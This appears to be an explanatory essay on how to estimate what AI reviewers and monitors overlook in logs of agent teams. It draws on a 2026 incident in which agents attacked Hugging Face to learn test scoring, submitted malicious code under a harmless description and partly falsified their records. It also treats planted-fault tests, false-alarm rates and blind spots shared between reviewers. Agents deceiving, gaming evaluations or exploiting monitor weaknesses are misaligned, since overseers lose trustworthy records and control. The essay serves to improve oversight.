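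Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their AI analysts were unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysts also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents on the board had approved it. A second opinion from the same model is evidently a poor check on this bias.

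About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest ran an internal OpenAI model. The investigators noticed no case of an analyst lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have detected one.

Checking the AI analysts' work meant reading well over a thousand pages, which at 500 words a page would take one person more than 35 hours. The investigators had little time for the results of three of the sweeps, including the two most directly concerned with what happened between agents, which covered large joint projects and team structures. They read many messages and parts of many transcripts themselves, but an AI analyst had usually picked out the passages.

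Some important findings therefore rest partly on work that nobody checked closely. The report concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal answers. It cites an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysis classified about 60% as mainly seeking information about the scoring and roughly 30% as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators did not have time to inspect these classifications carefully, and they note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

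The sweeps produced false alarms and misses. The sweep for agents that had considered alerting a person returned 10 cases, of which only three to six were genuine. The sweep for records that agents had partly falsified flagged 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but missed several cases that the investigators found separately, including one by the agent that had started the board.

Wijk and colleagues believe that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of their analysts' errors, but they say they could not have done a similar investigation without AI in the time available. Both claims seem right, given that three people could have read perhaps one transcript in full in that time.

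### How much of the activity the transcripts covered

On the third visit, the investigators repeated their test of completeness with the larger set. They took 100 random messages from 7 to 13 July, leaving out files, and told an AI agent to search exhaustively for the action that had produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages and identified the responsible agent for another six. It could not trace the last one. (The report's detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so one of its categories is probably too high by one.)

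The investigators concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it. The difference comes from gaps in the transcripts. Three of the sampled messages appeared on the board between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after their authors' transcripts ended.

Two others came from an agent whose computing environment had been reset, which erased part of its transcript and its memory of that period. The agent later mentioned in its reasoning that it had found messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Those messages were still on the board, so the investigators could tell that part of the transcript was missing. A reviewer with only that agent's trace might not have noticed the gap.

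The sample came from the main board, so it did not cover messages that agents sent through other channels. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the repository. The investigators thought this estimate was plausible but did not check it carefully. They found that agents had also shared some files outside the repository.

The tracing also relied on the same kind of AI analyst that had made mistakes elsewhere. The set would look less complete than it was if the analyst overlooked an author, as happened on the second visit, and more complete if it matched a message to the wrong agent. But checking 100 matches by hand is far more practical for a person than reading 1,300 transcripts.

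## Measuring how much a review has missed

The July 2026 investigators could estimate how much of the agents' activity their transcripts contained, but that estimate did not measure how much their AI analysts had overlooked in them. A review can miss a fault because the log lacks it, because nobody read that part of the log, or because the reader did not recognise it.

The recorded share is how much of the relevant activity got into the log. The reviewed share is how much of the log a reviewer read. The recognised share is how many of the faults in that part the reviewer noticed and reported. If faults occur evenly throughout the activity, the share of all faults that a review finds is

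found = recorded × reviewed × recognised

A high value for one factor reveals nothing about the other two. Each of these invented reviews has two excellent values and still finds fewer than one fault in five:

| Main weakness | Recorded | Reviewed | Recognised | Found |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Poor logging | 20% | 100% | 95% | 19% |
| Little reading | 95% | 20% | 95% | 18% |
| Weak reviewer | 95% | 100% | 20% | 19% |

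Faults may not be spread evenly through a record, though. If a crash cuts off the end of a log, the log may contain 98% of the steps but lack the one that caused the crash. The share of text read also overstates how much of the record has been checked for faults between agents. A reviewer that reads two of four equally long traces has read half the text but can compare only one of the six pairs of agents.

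In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe an agent at their company, Lumivate, that takes food and drink orders. An automatic judge, a model that reads each test conversation in full, scores the agent's work. In 100 conversations, human reviewers found 23 distinct defects, while the judge's pass-or-fail verdict failed none of the conversations. The judge had often written a note about a suspected bug, but the verdict still missed it because it depended only on whether the agent had stopped responding or broken a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 such notes, and none affected the verdict.

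### Tracing a random sample

To estimate the recorded share, a tester can take random events from a source other than the log, such as payments on a bank statement, and look for each one in the log. If a share p of events is missing, the chance that n random events are all present is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 100 events and none missing, the largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence solves

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

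which gives about 3%. A useful shortcut is 3/n, so 300 events with none missing would lower the limit to 1%. The size of the log hardly matters.

One missing event in a sample of 100 raises the upper limit on the share missed to about 4.7%. Wijk and colleagues had one untraced message in their sample of 100, so their figure of "well over 95%" is a reasonable best estimate but not a safe minimum.

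To check a log for missing events, reviewers need a sample of events from another source, because any event sampled from the log is already in it. If they sample only messages, they still won't know whether the log is missing files or payments.

A careful person can also test the recognised share by rereading a random sample of the items that the reviewers did not flag. In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) prove that, without assumptions about the reviewers, only such an audit can determine how much they missed. The number of items to reread doesn't grow with the number of reviewers. In their example, reviewers select 200 of 1,000 items, and an audit of 192 of the other 800 estimates the number of missed items to within 5% of the whole collection, or 50 items either way. An estimate that rough is of little use unless faults are common.

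### Planting known faults

When faults are rare, a tester can plant some in sound runs and count how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds 40 of 50 planted faults, its estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 66% to 90%.

A reviewer that flags everything would find all 50, so *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) compared each faulty run with the sound run it came from. In a simulated customer-support desk, a scripted agent handled refund requests in six steps. A program then made one change to a run, such as skipping the required eligibility check, and replayed the tool calls to keep the results consistent. This produced 300 faulty runs to test alongside 100 sound ones.

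One reviewer, a model with 14 billion parameters, read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four of the six kinds of fault, the reply was identical to the one in the sound run, so the reviewer had no way to detect the fault. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the kind of fault. It flagged the sound originals just as often, which Mohammadi's measure of paired discrimination exposes:

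Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their sound originals flagged

Here Δ was 0. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged every fault of these four kinds and none of the 100 sound runs. A smaller model flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so it found 99% of the faults but could not tell faulty runs from sound ones.

These runs have one agent and six steps, so they do not cover faults between agents or deep in a long record. A tester could plant a fault between agents in a sound version of the invented cost-forecasting run by deleting "in thousands of dollars" from the planner's specification and rerunning every later step. Without the rerun, the coder's work might still use thousands, and the reviewer could notice a contradiction that a real run would not contain. Mohammadi's test has a similar flaw in 75 runs, where the reply states the correct refund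 although the agent paid out a different amount.

The tester should also plant the same omission early, midway and late in records of equal length. Results for interaction faults should be reported separately from those for local faults, because a reviewer that finds 81 of 90 local faults but only one of 10 interaction faults still scores 82% overall.

Many copies of one fault provide less evidence than the same number of different faults. Mohammadi added an invented promise to the reply in 50 runs, each time using one of four sentences. The reviewer that checked each step caught one of these sentences all eight times it appeared, but caught only one of the 42 uses of the other three, so for this kind of fault the test was closer to four trials than to 50.

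Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. When a language model ran the support desk in place of the script, 13 of its 60 runs had faults that Mohammadi's automatic checks could detect. In all 13, the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking reviewer flagged six of them, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. The same model produced and reviewed the 60 runs, so it may have misunderstood the task in the same way both times.

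### Comparing two reviewers

The overlap between two independent reviewers of the same record gives an estimate without any planting. Suppose one finds 30 faults, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all faults, the total is

N = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together they found 36, so about four remain. Biologists use this calculation, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, to count animals, but it is rough with numbers this small. Chapman's corrected version, which *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies to a different problem, gives a 95% interval of about 34 to 45 for the total.

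*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) states the assumptions behind the estimate. The set of faults must stay the same, all faults must be equally easy to find, the searches must be independent, and items must be matched correctly between the lists.

Reviews of agent teams can easily violate these assumptions. If the record also contains 20 interaction faults that neither reviewer can see, the true total is 60, but the estimate is still 40. The estimate can also be too low when every fault is visible to both reviewers but some are harder to find. Suppose a record has 20 easy faults, which each reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 30% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 24 faults and 18 are found by both, which gives an estimate of 32 instead of 40.

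Failing to match two reports of the same fault can instead raise the estimate. One reviewer might report that the planner left out a unit and the other that the coder made a wrong assumption, although both describe the same failure. If three of the 18 shared faults go unmatched in this way, the estimate rises to 48.

Chang and Zhang use the overlap to set a minimum for the number of missed faults rather than to estimate it. If the second reviewer is at least as likely to find a fault that the first found as one that the first missed, both missed at least 12 × 6 / 18 = 4 faults. The overlap doesn't set a maximum. Comparing the two lists can also help decide whether another reviewer is worth adding. If the reviewers are interchangeable, a third would find at most nine new faults on average, half of the 12 + 6 = 18 that only one reviewer found.

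Language models are likely to share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors coincide, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between two different kinds of judge. According to Chang and Zhang's analysis, no amount of agreement alone can show that reviewers are right. Xu saw this with an early version of the customer-data benchmark, which two leading models had approved. In 25 of 28 comparable pairs, the leaked value was the larger or later one, and neither model noticed that this pattern could reveal the answer. Fixing the flaw overturned three of Xu's findings.

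Two human reviewers may make a more useful pair, though people miss faults too. In Zhang, Wang and Lei's study, two annotators read the same 80 conversations without seeing the judge's scores. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, with eight in common. That overlap gives an estimate of about 17 defective conversations in total, of which the two had found 16 between them. Software engineers have used the same method to decide when to stop inspecting a document, but *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates.

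### Scores by record length

A single average can hide poor performance on long records. Suppose a reviewer finds 90% of the faults in short records and 30% in long ones. On a benchmark with 90 short and 10 long records, it would score 84%. It would find only 42% of the faults in a developer's own records if four-fifths of those were long.

Each length group needs sound runs as well as faulty ones, because false alarms can also change with length, as they did when monitors rated long runs as suspicious even though they were sound. Each group must also be large enough, because a reviewer that makes no mistakes on 10 long records could still have an error rate of about 25%.

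If a reviewer has to stop a running team, the timing of its warning also matters. Pramod and colleagues give a monitor credit only if its first flag comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harm. All their monitors scored poorly on this measure when someone had split a harmful task into several requests, even though some were good at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones.

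### False alarms

Local review multiplies the chances of a false alarm. If each of 50 reviewers wrongly flags 1% of sound traces, and their errors are independent, the share of sound runs with at least one flag is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

For 50 independent reviewers to flag only 1% of sound runs between them, each could raise a false alarm on only about one sound trace in 5,000. Confirming that rate would take roughly 15,000 sound traces with no false alarms. The step-checking reviewer raised none on 100 sound runs, but Mohammadi's 95% interval for its false-alarm rate still goes up to 3.6%. At that rate, 50 independent reviewers would flag 84% of sound runs.

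Requiring two flags before anyone acts would cut the 39% to about 9%. But if only one trace contains the evidence and its reviewer recognises it 80% of the time, the team would act on only 31% of such faults, because another reviewer would also have to raise a false alarm in the same run.

Broader checks have a similar drawback. Xu had monitors compare two runs of the same request for signs of leaked data. When the monitors compared only the detail the customer had asked for, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When they compared everything, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of sound sessions.

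Even a low false-alarm rate produces mostly wrong flags when faults are rare. Take 10,000 runs, 10 of them faulty, and a reviewer with 80% detection and 1% false alarms:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Faulty runs | 8 | 2 |
| Sound runs | 100 | 9,890 |

Only 8 of the 108 flags, about 7%, are correct. If the same reviewer were tested on a benchmark where half the runs are faulty, almost 99% of its flags would be correct. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1, a common score that combines the share of faults found with the share of flags that are correct, because it depends on how many runs are faulty. They instead report the share of faults found when the false-alarm rate is kept below 10%, but at that limit this reviewer would wrongly flag nearly 1,000 runs to find eight faults.

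To rule out three or more missed faults at 95% confidence, an auditor would have to reread about 6,250 of the 9,892 unflagged runs and find no faults.

If the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f are known, the Rogan–Gladen formula, which Zhang, Wang and Lei apply to their judge, estimates the true share of faulty runs from the share a that the reviewer flagged:

π = (a − f) / (d − f)

With a = 1.08%, d = 80% and f = 1%, the formula gives about 0.1%, or 10 runs in 10,000. If f were 0.9% instead, the same flags would imply about 23 runs in 10,000. For rare faults, the estimate therefore depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which few tests measure precisely. The formula is no help if the reviewer never flags anything, as with the ordering agent's official verdict.

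The ordering agent's judge may have found fewer real bugs than its notes suggest. It noted a suspected bug in 57% of conversations, while the two annotators together found defects in only 20% of the conversations they reviewed. If the samples are comparable and the annotators did not miss many defects, well over half of the judge's notes were false alarms.

### Disputed labels

When annotators disagree about the right answer, a reviewer's measured accuracy can be too low or too high. Suppose a reviewer finds the truly responsible step in 60% of runs, and 80% of a benchmark's labels are right. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' and they never choose the same wrong step, the reviewer scores 48%. Under the same assumptions, a second reviewer with a true accuracy of 50% scores 40%, so the measured gap between them is eight points instead of 10. A reviewer that matched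 every label, including the wrong ones, would score 100%, even though a flawless reviewer would score only 80%.

The Who&When annotators marked some labels as uncertain, so researchers could report scores separately for those they were sure of. This would show how much of a reviewer's error rate comes from the uncertain cases, though the certain ones may also be easier to review.

Zhang, Wang and Lei argue that errors in human labels can only widen the gap between their judge and a human reviewer, because people overlook defects. But people also report defects that aren't there. In another batch, a verifier who tried to refute each finding confirmed only 85 of 147 suspected problems. The 23 defects come from a single analyst's review, so some may be doubtful. The official verdict flagged nothing, so it missed whichever of them are real.

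### Ranking agents over many runs

Zhang and colleagues' tests on Magentic-One's logs suggested that a reviewer that is often wrong about single runs can still tell a developer which agent to improve first. Suppose the planner causes 50% of a team's failures, the coder 30% and the tester 20%. A reviewer names the right agent in 55% of failed runs and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. Over 1,000 failed runs, it would blame the planner about 388 times, the coder 323 times and the tester 290 times. The chance of it blaming the coder more often than the planner would be less than 1%. With only 50 failed runs, the chance of it blaming the planner more often than the coder would be about 70%.

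This works because the mistakes are random. Another reviewer might recognise all of the tester's faults and 55% of the other agents' faults, but wrongly blame the tester for the rest. It would be right in 64% of single runs, more often than the first reviewer, but it would blame the tester in 56% of runs and the planner in 27.5%. It would therefore wrongly rank the tester above the planner, and reviewing more runs would only make that ranking look more certain.

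Planting faults in each agent's work can reveal the bias and help correct it. If the reviewer recognises 55% of the planner's planted faults and never blames the planner for another agent's faults, the planner's true share of failures is 27.5% / 0.55 = 50%. The accuracy of this correction depends on how closely the planted faults resemble real ones. If real planner faults are harder to recognise, it will still understate the planner's share.
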